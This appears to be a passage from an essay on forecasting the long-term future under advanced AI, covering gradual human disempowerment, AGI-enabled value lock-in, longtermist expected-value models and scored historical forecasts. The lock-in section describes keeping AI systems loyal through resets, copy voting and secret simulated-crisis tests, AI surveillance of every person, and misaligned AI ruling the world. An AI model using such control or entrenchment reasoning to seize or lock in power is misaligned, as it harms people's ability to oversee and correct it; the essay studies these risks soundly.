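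A state needs its citizens to pay taxes, fight, police and run its offices. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, which limits what even a dictator can do. AI could replace all of these people and could help a government detect protests before they start. Elections might continue while officials relied on AI to draft laws and explain what those laws meant.

Cultural ideas have always depended on people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems also create, choose and pass on ideas, a harmful idea could survive without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues describe an early and mostly harmless example in "Sydney", a moody character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could easily imitate it.

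#### How losses spread

People usually expect one institution to correct another. If workers lose their income, for example, the government can tax AI companies and use the money to support the workers. A flowchart in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) leads from the wide use of AI, through job losses, to people who can't afford to survive. Much of the protection against that outcome therefore has to come from meeting people's needs after they lose their jobs.

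Kulveit and colleagues reply that such support moves the problem from the economy to politics. Suppose wages fall from 60% of national income to 5%, and the government pays citizens the difference. They can buy as much as before, but more than nine-tenths of their income depends on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If they lose political influence, they can lose their income too. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence the government and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

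The best evidence for the political part comes from rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say that these governments tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The pattern is suggestive, but political scientists disagree about how much oil causes it. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found in 2011 that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests strong institutions can outlast a government's need for taxes, at least for some decades and while the state still needs people for other things.

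The evidence on labour is less clear. Workers' share of income stayed stable over a century of automation, which shows that machines can replace many kinds of work without making workers unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved to harder ones, whereas AI could eventually do the harder tasks as well. They illustrate this with a simple model in which wages grow and then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. The necessary tasks that still require people become more valuable at first, but once too few remain to keep everyone busy, workers have to compete with machines on price. If this model is right, high wages late in the process would not show that workers are safe, much as population growth hid the failure of the 1960 equation for years.

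*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay by the economist Charles Jones, gives a reason to expect the process to take longer. Jones points out that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors per person than in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive, because other parts of their work still limit them. If AI can instantly do the tasks that take up half of a worker's time but none of the rest, the worker's output only doubles. The remaining tasks, which Jones calls weak links, can delay the loss of human influence for as long as they exist, but Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with what happens after they are gone.

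Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* likewise separates the near future from the distant one. Better technology could hold wages up for a time by making labour more productive. Eventually technological progress would probably slow, and land and energy would become the main limits on production. Human wages could well then fall below what people need to live.

### Critics of the gradual scenario

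Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. The society they describe slides towards disaster without serious opposition, while in real history people organise, resist and change their minds. He compares the effect of expectations to a bank run, in which depositors who believe the bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. In the same way, the expectation of very powerful AI could set off a social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before such AI exists.

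The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and they discuss protest and regulation at length. But they mostly explain why resistance might fail, and neither they nor Jedlička estimates how often it would. He describes his historical comparisons as mainly heuristic, and he wants to widen the range of plausible futures rather than choose among them. If he is right, the future is harder to predict than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. People may have more influence over it, or they may have less, since a violent conflict can leave everyone worse off without anyone intending it.

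Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found a similar weakness in a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, few of which considered politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies. The criticism is fair for much of the older literature, but they searched for papers in September 2024, before *Gradual Disempowerment* came out, and that paper is mainly about institutions. Neither Jedlička nor the review offers a numerical model or an experiment that could show how strong the opposing forces are.

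Other critics accept that these pressures exist but doubt that they would defeat people with good AI advisers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum critique, praises the point about culture in particular. Critics of the economic argument say that people could own shares in the whole economy through index funds and that governments could tax AI. If AI systems did what their users wanted, they could also warn users who were heading into a trap and help them negotiate a way out. Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, called this last objection a good one, but replied that races to the bottom would still be hard to avoid because people compete at so many levels.

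Similarly, a fishing captain's excellent adviser can explain that the fish will run out and draft a fair quota, but the quota works only if the other captains keep to it. Good advisers on every boat would make an agreement easier to reach and cheating easier to detect. Shares have a related weakness, because they are worth something only while courts and police enforce the owner's claim. So the critics have shown that there are ways out, but these depend on institutions still responding to people when they are needed.

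Retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies they have considerable influence and receive a good share of public spending. This shows that a group doesn't have to be economically necessary to keep its power. But retired people vote alongside workers who tend to support them, because those workers are often their children and expect to retire themselves. If hardly anyone worked, that support would have to come from somewhere else.

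Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic than Kulveit and colleagues, who say only that gradual disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he expects disempowerment by default even if developers succeed in making AI obey its users, and thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measurements that could help show who is right, including the share of national income that goes to AI, the proportion of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the proportion of popular culture that people still create. If AI's share of income, decisions and culture grew while people's wishes continued to shape laws and markets as much as before, that would count against the theory.

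### Whether anyone was ever in control

Hanson accepts much of the forecast but denies that it describes a loss. He argues that descendants, among whom he counts AIs, have always become more capable than their ancestors and changed their values, even when their ancestors disapproved. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he says that people are already giving AIs a tendency to value things like laughter, friendship, art, law and liberty, and that AIs will pass these values on to the AIs they help to build. He compares fighting AIs because they are strange to forbidding anyone to leave Earth in case people in space became more powerful.

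Others share part of this view of history. According to *The future of values*, if things continue as they have for thousands of years, our distant descendants' values will seem as strange to us as ours would to our distant ancestors. In an interview that Wilbin published, Duvenaud himself gives examples of people who lost power without any AI. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth, and kings with absolute power became figureheads.

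Duvenaud thinks AI is different because earlier governments and companies always had to keep some humans happy and healthy enough to run them. That need gave at least some people bargaining power, though it didn't firmly limit how badly governments and companies could treat everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues add that even brutal regimes in the past depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. The English aristocrats lost influence to other humans with similar needs, and the aristocrats' grandchildren could get jobs in the new industries.

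The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of control. Nobody in 1500 could have decided what people would value in 2000, so Hanson is right that no generation has controlled the values of the distant future. But people can change what happens to them in the next few years by rioting over the price of bread or voting out a government. Kulveit and colleagues are mostly worried about losing this short-term influence, which people can have without controlling the values of the distant future.

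They also disagree about what matters. If AIs that love music and treat one another fairly replaced humanity peacefully, Hanson would see a family doing well, while many people would see a disaster. Forecasting wages can't settle who is right. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, takes seriously Hanson's claim that human values would change drastically even without AI. He notes that, on Hanson's account, such changes have come less from rational reflection than from competition, chance and economic change. Someone who accepts that account could conclude that people should worry about the future of both human and AI values, rather than neither.

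Hanson admits that people alive today could suffer. He hopes they might retire on their investments, but says this is far from assured if culture changes as much in ten years as it would in a thousand at present rates. He recommends insurance that would pay out if AI suddenly took most jobs. He objects mainly to attempts to control what future minds value. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, he wrote that keeping those minds loyal to approved values would require stopping every team that wanted to build something else, and that he was wary of the concentration of power needed even to try. This is a serious drawback, and people who want more control over the future have to say who would hold that power and who could remove them.

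### What competition makes predictable

Competition helps forecasters predict prices. If many people can make something and nobody can keep newcomers out, its price will fall close to the cost of making it, whether it is a loaf of bread or an hour of an em's work. A forecaster can know this without knowing who the sellers are or what they want. Competition also makes habits that cost more than they bring in tend to become rarer, unless something protects them, so forecasters can predict some of what will decline.

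To apply the rule to a particular habit, however, a forecaster has to know the habit's drawbacks and benefits, which are often unclear before the technology exists. Rest looks wasteful until someone finds that tired workers make expensive mistakes. Honesty may lose a salesman one deal but help him win ten more later. Bostrom could not say whether a conscious mind would be more or less efficient than an unconscious one, and for the same reason nobody can say whether competition would preserve kindness among AIs.

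We can infer little about timing from competition either. The wage in Hanson's example ends near $1 whether the fall takes a month or fifty years, but people with fifty years to respond could save, vote and change the law. We also can't infer from competition who will own the machines. Wages could be exactly the same whether every family holds shares in AI companies or twenty people own them all.

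A forecaster also cannot assume that competition will last. One company or country may defeat the rest, or the competitors may agree on rules and enforce them. The future would then depend much more on what the winner or the rule-makers want, and the cost of running a copy would no longer be much help in predicting it.

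## Lock-in: values or institutions fixed for a very long time

Lock-in means that some feature of civilisation, such as its ruling values, stays fixed for a very long time. Whoever ended competition, by winning it or by enforcing common rules, might also be able to keep the world the way they wanted it. Some writers think advanced technology could make lock-in possible, and that the far future would then be easier to predict than the near future, which is almost the reverse of Vinge's claim.

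### The track hypothesis

Bostrom made an early version of this argument in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He assumed that builders could give a superintelligence the values they intended, and that those values would then shape the world. A forecaster could therefore start by listing the values that the most influential people are fairly likely to hold when somebody builds the first superintelligence. Each value has an attractor, the state of the world in which that value is realised as fully as possible. Bostrom predicted that the world would probably settle into one of these attractors. He called this the track hypothesis, because once events are on a track they inexorably approach its end.

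Someone who accepts the hypothesis doesn't have to foresee a superintelligence's inventions to forecast the far future, just as a spectator doesn't have to foresee a chess engine's moves to predict that it will win. Most of the uncertainty is about which value will prevail, and people might settle that within a few years. After that, a forecast for a million years ahead could be more reliable than one made today for 2050.

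Bostrom qualified the claim by noting that life in such a world would be hard to imagine, and that even someone who knew which value would win might be unable to compute what the world would look like. For example, nobody knows which arrangement of matter would produce the most pleasure possible.

The hypothesis also applies better to some values than to others. A ruler who always wants more of something will eventually use everything within reach to get it, but one who wants only safety and comfort leaves most of the universe free for other purposes. If the locked-in value is that people should decide for themselves, forecasters still have to predict what people will decide.

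### How an institution might last for millions of years

The track hypothesis depends on values staying the same for a very long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how that might happen in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume that people have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that people could then build institutions that would pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim only that this is feasible and say little about how likely it is.

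No government has yet come close to this kind of lock-in. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Finnveden and his co-authors argue, however, that the usual causes of change could disappear. A world government would have no foreign enemies, AI systems don't age, and an army of loyal machines wouldn't join a coup.

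The evidence on ageing is mixed. Caplan attributes most of the ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China to new leaders replacing old ones. But Sandberg's analysis suggests that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only about four years longer. A ruler who wanted to last would apparently have to remove several causes of change at once.

#### Storing the values

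A written constitution gives little guidance on problems its drafters never imagined. With AGI, an institution could store a whole mind that understood the constitution and consult that mind about new cases. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

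Computers can store such a mind almost without error by keeping several copies and correcting any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being wrong when the institution checks it, and the errors are independent. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 checks. With five copies it is wrong about once in 100,000, and with eleven about once in 2.3 billion. More efficient codes need much less extra storage.

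The calculation fails if one event damages most of the copies at once, as a meteorite would if they were all in one building. The institution would spread them around the world so that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate sabotage could destroy them all.

#### Keeping the AI systems loyal

An institution could store its values perfectly and still drift away from them. AI systems have to learn about the world to act competently, and learning may change their values. Human values seem to be spread over many habits and intuitions. If an AI's values are like that, its supervisors can't be sure that new knowledge will leave those values unchanged.

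The institution could respond by starting a fresh copy of the original mind for every important decision and teaching it only what it needed to know. It could brief several copies in different ways and have them discuss the question and vote. It could also reset its other systems often and test them in simulated crises, without telling them whether a crisis was real.

A vote among copies of a mind can remove random drift in their values, but it can't correct a change that most of them share. An argument that would change the original mind's values would probably change those of every copy that heard it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a very cautious institution could keep its systems away from such arguments, or even stop all progress in philosophy and technology.

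They also consider that institutions that kept thinking about ethics might all reach similar conclusions, whatever values they started with. The far future might then be predictable, but the institutions' founders couldn't choose it unless they stopped that thinking.

All of this assumes that developers can make an AI system reliably pursue a chosen goal. Nobody has solved this problem, known as the alignment problem, but lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of it, because human-level AI would be enough and an institution without competitors could use slow, expensive methods. Finnveden and his co-authors expect that if developers fail even at this and keep building more capable systems, misaligned AI will end up ruling the world.

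#### Keeping rivals out

The institution would also have to defend itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up, which no group of countries has ever come close to doing.

Natural disasters worry them less. They cite Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or permanent collapse. At that rate, humanity would have a 37% chance of avoiding both for a million years. AI systems that ran on nuclear power and didn't need food could have better odds, because asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust and killing crops.

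To prevent a rebellion, the institution could in the extreme case assign one loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting computers with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8.3 billion people all day would cost about $730 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. If it kept falling at the slowest of those rates, the surveillance would cost about $20 trillion a year after twenty years. At the fastest, it would cost about $2.4 trillion a year after ten. Finnveden and his co-authors doubt that an institution would need such thorough surveillance, since it could focus on preventing people from building very destructive weapons or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

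They are most confident about storage and defence, and less confident that nothing would ever change the AI systems' values. They think a powerful alien civilisation is the most likely thing to end an established lock-in, though probably not for billions of years. Nobody can test forecasts like these, and others who rely on lock-in have admitted that such forecasts have little support. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this may be the most important century in history, listed lock-in as a weak point of his case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

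### What physics determines

Forecasters can also say something about the far future without knowing anyone's values. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what it would take to send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. In their plan, machines dismantle Mercury over about 31 years and use the material to surround the Sun with solar collectors. Fixed launchers then launch the probes, because a rocket that carries its own fuel wastes most of the energy. The launches use about as much energy as the Sun gives out in six hours. When a probe arrives, it builds more collectors and sends probes to the other stars in its galaxy.

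The journeys would take much longer than the preparations. At half the speed of light, a probe would need about five million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. Astronomers can also roughly date the end of the process. They expect the Earth to become uninhabitable for complex life in one or two billion years, and the last stars to burn out in about 100 trillion years.

These calculations give limits on how far a civilisation could spread and how long it could last, if present physics is right. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) states this condition and adds that what the probes would do after they arrive is a separate question.

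The answer to that question could make an enormous difference. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* compares two ways of using a star. If people live on Earth-like planets, an average star might support 300 million of them. If machines use most of the star's energy to run simulated minds, it might support the equivalent of 10²⁵ human lives at a time, about 30 million billion times as many. Both futures are consistent with the same physical laws, so a forecaster can't use those laws to predict which will happen, whether the minds would be happy, who would own the stars, or whether anybody would want to leave Earth.

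### Who controls a locked-in future

Writers disagree about whether lock-in is a claim about prediction or about control. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord says that it happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a feature becomes locked in when people could not have predicted its long-run outcome beforehand, but only a few outcomes remain likely afterwards.

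They avoid Ord's definition because it depends on whose options count. Suppose a dictator could abolish the regime tomorrow but never will. The regime's future is predictable but not impossible to change. Forethought's essay treats cases like this as central examples of lock-in. *What is lock-in* reports Riedel's narrower definition, which requires a single top-level decision-maker whose values never change.

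A group that deliberately founds such an order may have more control over the distant future than anyone has ever had, because its members choose among possible futures and know fairly well what each choice will lead to. They stay in control as long as they can amend the rules. But if they make the rules binding even on themselves and later change their minds, they have lost control of the order, even though it still works as they designed it.

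For everyone else, the order may be easy to predict and nearly impossible to change. MacAskill adds that they may not object, because a dictator could design future citizens to approve of the regime and would then hardly need to watch them. Such citizens would always get the political outcomes they wanted, but because their wishes would be fixed in advance, they would control nothing by Chin and colleagues' definition.

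Other arrangements give the public more control but make the future harder to predict. An institution could resist all changes except those made by democratic vote. Anyone could then predict that there would still be elections in ten thousand years, but not who would win them or what the laws would be.

Lock-in can happen without anyone planning it. If independent groups set off in different directions at close to the speed of light, they might never be able to coordinate again. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claimed them first could keep them indefinitely, so a rule such as "finders keepers" could permanently determine who owned the galaxy. People who wrote that rule for some short-term reason would have had enormous influence over the future, but not the conditional forecasts they needed to use it.

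### How long a good deed lasts

Some people alive today hope to influence the far future, though they are not in the founders' position. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions affect the very long-run future. Tarsney distinguishes two objections to it. The control challenge is that nothing people do now could improve the far future much, even if they were perfectly informed. The epistemic challenge is that some actions would improve it, but people can't tell which.

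He thinks the epistemic challenge is much more plausible. Someone who knew how likely each action was to lead to each outcome could write a book of exact instructions for the world's leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it. An ordinary person is physically able to type the same book but doesn't know what to write. On this view, people have little control over the far future mainly because they can't predict what each possible action would lead to.

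Tarsney's model is about actions that aim to put the world into a better state and keep it there, such as preventing human extinction. Suppose events that cancel the difference occur at a constant yearly rate r. The chance that the difference lasts for T years is then

e^(−rT)

Tarsney starts counting 1,000 years from now because he assumes people can predict the nearer future in more detail. An event can cancel the difference an action makes, either by undoing the good result or by bringing it about anyway. For example, if people died out and another intelligent species replaced them, it would matter less from then on whether someone had once saved humanity.

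If the chance r that the difference ends in any given year is 0.1%, the difference has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years but only a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000. Tarsney weighs this against the growth of a civilisation that spreads through space at a steady speed, so that the number of stars it has reached grows roughly with the cube of time. The total benefit is then roughly proportional to the integral of t³e^(−rt) over all future time, which equals 6/r⁴. Making r ten times smaller therefore makes the benefit about ten thousand times larger.

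He compares spending $1 million on preventing extinction with spending it on health programmes in poor countries. He assumes that if everyone alive worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, they could raise humanity's chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by about 2 in 100 trillion. The last column of the table gives the resulting benefit as a multiple of the health programmes' benefit.

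| Yearly rate r | Difference lasts 1,000 years | Difference lasts 10,000 years | Benefit compared with health programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | 0.0003 |
| 0.0135% | 87% | 26% | 1 |
| 0.001% | 99% | 90% | 33,000 |
| 0.0001% | 99.9% | 99% | 47 million |

Preventing extinction therefore does more good if such events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. If people never leave the solar system, the threshold is about once every 80 million years.

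Nobody knows r, and averaging the possible rates gives the wrong answer. If 0.1% and 0.001% are equally likely, the chance that a difference lasts 10,000 years is about 45%, nearly all of it from the lower rate. Putting the average rate into the formula gives only 0.6%. Uncertainty about r therefore strengthens the case for longtermism. Tarsney finds that even a one-in-a-million chance of space settlement combined with a rate of 0.0001% or less is enough to favour preventing extinction. He is uneasy because the conclusion then depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

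#### Whether the rate stays constant

Tarsney suspects that r is higher for reforms of values and institutions than for preventing extinction, because later generations can undo a reform or make it themselves. MacAskill disagrees, arguing that lasting institutions run by AGI, very long lives and the settlement of space could make values last about as long as extinction would. He also thinks extinction is a less special case than it seems, because another species on Earth would probably develop a civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived, and aliens might settle this part of the universe if no species from Earth did.

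According to Forethought, a government could also lower its rate of failure over time. Rulers who are secure for 10 years could use them to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage has a 10% chance of failing, the regime will almost certainly fall eventually, though it has a 35% chance of completing ten stages, which would take more than 10,000 years. If the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves at every stage, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. So to reach escape velocity, rulers must get better at avoiding failure as well as plan further ahead.

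MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may have achieved this, since their liberal values have survived in recognisable form for over 250 years. That is impressive by historical standards, but it provides little evidence about r. A feature would have a 78% chance of surviving for 250 years if r were 0.1% per year, and a 99.8% chance if r were 0.001%. People are also more likely to remember founders whose work lasted.

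He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely possible outcomes differ in value. He attributes most of that reduction to things other than human extinction or AI seizing power. The essay doesn't derive the figure from a model, so the figure is best read as one philosopher's judgement.

### Cluelessness

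Even when an effect is certain to last, people may not know whether it will be good or bad. In the 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves calls one form of this uncertainty simple cluelessness. For example, helping someone across a road delays a few drivers, which may change when they conceive a child, and so who lives in every later generation. One of those people could be a tyrant, but nobody has any reason to think that helping is more likely to lead to a tyrant than not helping. The unknown effects cancel out in the expected value, so people can ignore them and help.

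In complex cluelessness, people have reasons on both sides and don't know how to weigh them. Saving children's lives in a poor country may make its population larger or, if parents respond by having fewer children, smaller. There are arguments that either change would help later generations and arguments that it would harm them, and these effects don't obviously cancel out.

It is often unclear whether an attempt to influence lock-in would do more good than harm. Suppose a donor could help create a world agency that controls the most powerful AI. The agency might prevent a permanent dictatorship, worth +100 on some scale, or give the next dictator the means to rule, worth −100. The expected value is +20 if the chance of the good result is 60%, and −20 if it is 40%. A donor whose evidence supports anything from 40% to 60% can't tell whether the agency is worth creating.

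One reply is that the donor should still make a best estimate, because every choice, including doing nothing, is a bet. Tarsney's model assumes precise probabilities of this kind. With an estimate of 51%, the donor should support the agency, and with 49%, oppose it. But the evidence doesn't favour either number over the other. Andreas Mogensen argued in 2021 that if people use a range of probabilities instead, they may be unable to rank even an effective health charity above a much less effective one. This suggests that complex cluelessness is a problem for almost everyone who wants to do good, rather than a special reason to ignore the far future.

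Another reply is to choose actions that would help under many assumptions, such as keeping options open until people know more. Forethought's *Better Futures* includes proposals to prevent autocracy after AGI, make rules for space, slow an intelligence explosion, and adopt explicitly temporary commitments. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) cautions that nobody has vetted its proposals deeply.

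Keeping options open has a drawback, because people who can abolish a bad law can usually abolish a good one too. If MacAskill is right about escape velocity, temporary commitments are also risky, because the people who hold power for the first ten years may use that time to make the arrangement permanent. An expiry date would protect later generations only if somebody outside that group could enforce it.

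## Long-range forecasts checked against what happened

Forecasts for the next twenty or thirty years can be checked once that time has passed. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism. It lists a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century.

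In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright judged about 45 of the list's hundred forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser describes the scoring in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016). Eight people with scientific experience in industry and universities independently rated each forecast 1 if it was a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 if it was a good one that had come true, 3 if it might still happen, and 4 or 5 if it was plain wrong or absurd. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

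The judges gave their best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, the spread of computers in business, satellite broadcasts directly to homes, and many uses of lasers. They gave their worst to forecasts of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap defences against ballistic missiles.

Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields, which included transport, health, materials, defence and aerospace. He suspected that forecasters could see in 1967 that computers were steadily getting cheaper and more powerful, so they only had to assume the trend would continue, as people later did with the cost of solar panels.

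The forecasts mostly overestimated change. The economist John Kay wrote in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that anyone who had projected the pace of earlier progress in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living from 1966 would have expected far more change than came. They would have expected too little only in electronics. Some forecasts failed for reasons that had little to do with engineering. Kay wrote that automated grocery stores were feasible, but people didn't want them.

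The futurist Andy Hines later graded the same list. He found that 49 of the innovations had clearly happened and another 25 had come close, so a generous grader could report 74%, compared with the 45% that Albright's panel reported. Hines also mentions that he and his colleagues scored about 67% on their own forecasts, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his.

### Calibration

Whether 45% is a bad result depends on how sure Kahn and Wiener were. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A forecaster who is right 45% of the time is well calibrated if he claimed 45% confidence, but badly overconfident if he claimed 90%.

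Muehlhauser roughly estimated the probabilities that Kahn and Wiener left unstated. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates behind the list. They also listed 25 less likely innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they presumably put the hundred likelier innovations above 83%. On that reading, they were hugely overconfident. They could have replied that the book says it doesn't try to predict any particular aspect of the future, but it is hard to read a list of innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century" as anything other than predictions.

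### Why most old forecasts can't be scored

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far it could trust forecasts of ten years or more when making grants. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser, who worked there, concluded that he could learn very little from the historical record.

Many old forecasts are too vague to check. In 1964, for example, forecasters said that by 2000 automation would have advanced from menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A grader would have to decide whether to count a program that did well only on IQ tests, or one that played excellent chess. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check, and it was about 3% too high.

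Other forecasts are precise, but nobody kept the statistics needed to check them. Hardly any include probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. It is also hard to tell which forecasts were difficult. Anyone can build an excellent record by predicting that the world's population will exceed 5 billion in ten years, and only a comparison with a simple method, such as extending the current trend, would reveal that the record shows no skill. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because usually nobody planned to check their forecasts.

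Open Philanthropy funded a new study to get around these problems. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins extracted 769 forecasts from 17 documents and considered all but eight specific enough to assess. Muehlhauser still found the results hard to learn from, partly because there are difficulties beyond judging whether a forecast came true.

### Weapons for 2020

Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare technology around 2020. The sources included a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast was entirely true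 if anyone in the world had tested a working system, offered one for sale, or put one into use, even experimentally.

The average score was 0.76. As in Albright's study, forecasts about information scored highest, averaging 0.95 for sensors and 0.94 for electronic and cyber warfare. Forecasts about weapons that fire at visible targets averaged 0.50.

A few of these points required no foresight, because the list included opposing forecasts. One source predicted that no ground vehicle or aircraft would carry a laser weapon, while two others predicted that a combat aircraft would carry a laser able to destroy another aircraft. The list contains a similar pair about electromagnetic guns. One forecast in each pair was likely to be more or less right whatever happened, so a list that includes both will score about half on the subject even if nobody foresaw anything. Kott and Perconti also left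 out statements too vague to assess. This was unavoidable, but it makes the remaining forecasters look more careful than forecasters in general.

They considered another gap more serious. They scored the technologies that forecasters had predicted, but didn't count those that nobody in their sources had predicted. A forecaster could be right about all twenty inventions on a list and still miss the one that decided the next war. This gap matters a great deal for the claim that the future is unpredictable, because people who make that claim are usually worried about the technologies nobody predicted.

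The choice of scoring rule can matter more than the forecasters' skill. Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened close to the predicted date. Kott and Perconti explain that the allowed error was 30% of the distance forecast, so an invention predicted in 2000 for 2020 had to arrive between 2014 and 2026. Only 14% of forecasts for 11 or more years ahead passed, compared with 38% or 39% of shorter ones. If the invention arrived in 2005, the forecast would fail this test but pass Kott and Perconti's. People may be much better at predicting that something will be invented than at predicting when.

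| Forecasts | Years ahead | Right if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations, 1967 | 33 | Judges' average rating was good or better | 45% right |
| Mental health care, 1981 | 30 | Scenario happened, or failed to happen, as predicted | 13 of 18 right |
| Ground warfare, 1990s (Kott and Perconti) | 20 to 30 | A working system existed somewhere | Average score 0.76 |
| Many technologies (Fye et al.) | 11 or more | It happened close to the predicted date | 14% right |

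Kott and Perconti also describe mental health forecasts, but the sample of 18 scenarios is too small to prove much. Thirteen were right, and someone tossing a coin for each scenario would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time.

People seem to be worse at predicting what a technology will do to society than at predicting the technology itself. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself, and experts did no better in their own subjects than anyone else.

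### Twenty-five years of borders and bombs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of the problems on Muehlhauser's list by asking for probabilities on questions whose answers anyone could check later. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scores forecasts he gathered from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. He asked them how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about 40 possible secessions and border changes. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

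The study measures error with the Brier score. If f is the probability that the forecaster gave and x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

(f − x)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. After 25 years, the answer was yes for about 12% of the nuclear questions. A forecaster who answered 12% for every country would have been perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not have helped anyone decide whether to worry more about Pakistan or Sweden.

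On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other well-educated forecasters 0.057, where lower is better. Forecasting the true overall frequency every time, which nobody could have known in advance, would have scored about 0.08. Of the forecasts that put the chance above 50%, 23% of the specialists' were false alarms, compared with 45% of the others'. On borders, the two groups scored almost the same, 0.097 for specialists and 0.092 for the others, and both did better than the overall frequency, which would have scored about 0.13.

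*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by the same group, uses another measure, the chance that forecasters gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. For nuclear weapons over 25 years, this was 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for the others. For borders over only five years, it was 0.86. These forecasters could predict further ahead on a slow-moving subject than on a more turbulent one, so a single figure for how far ahead people can predict would be misleading.

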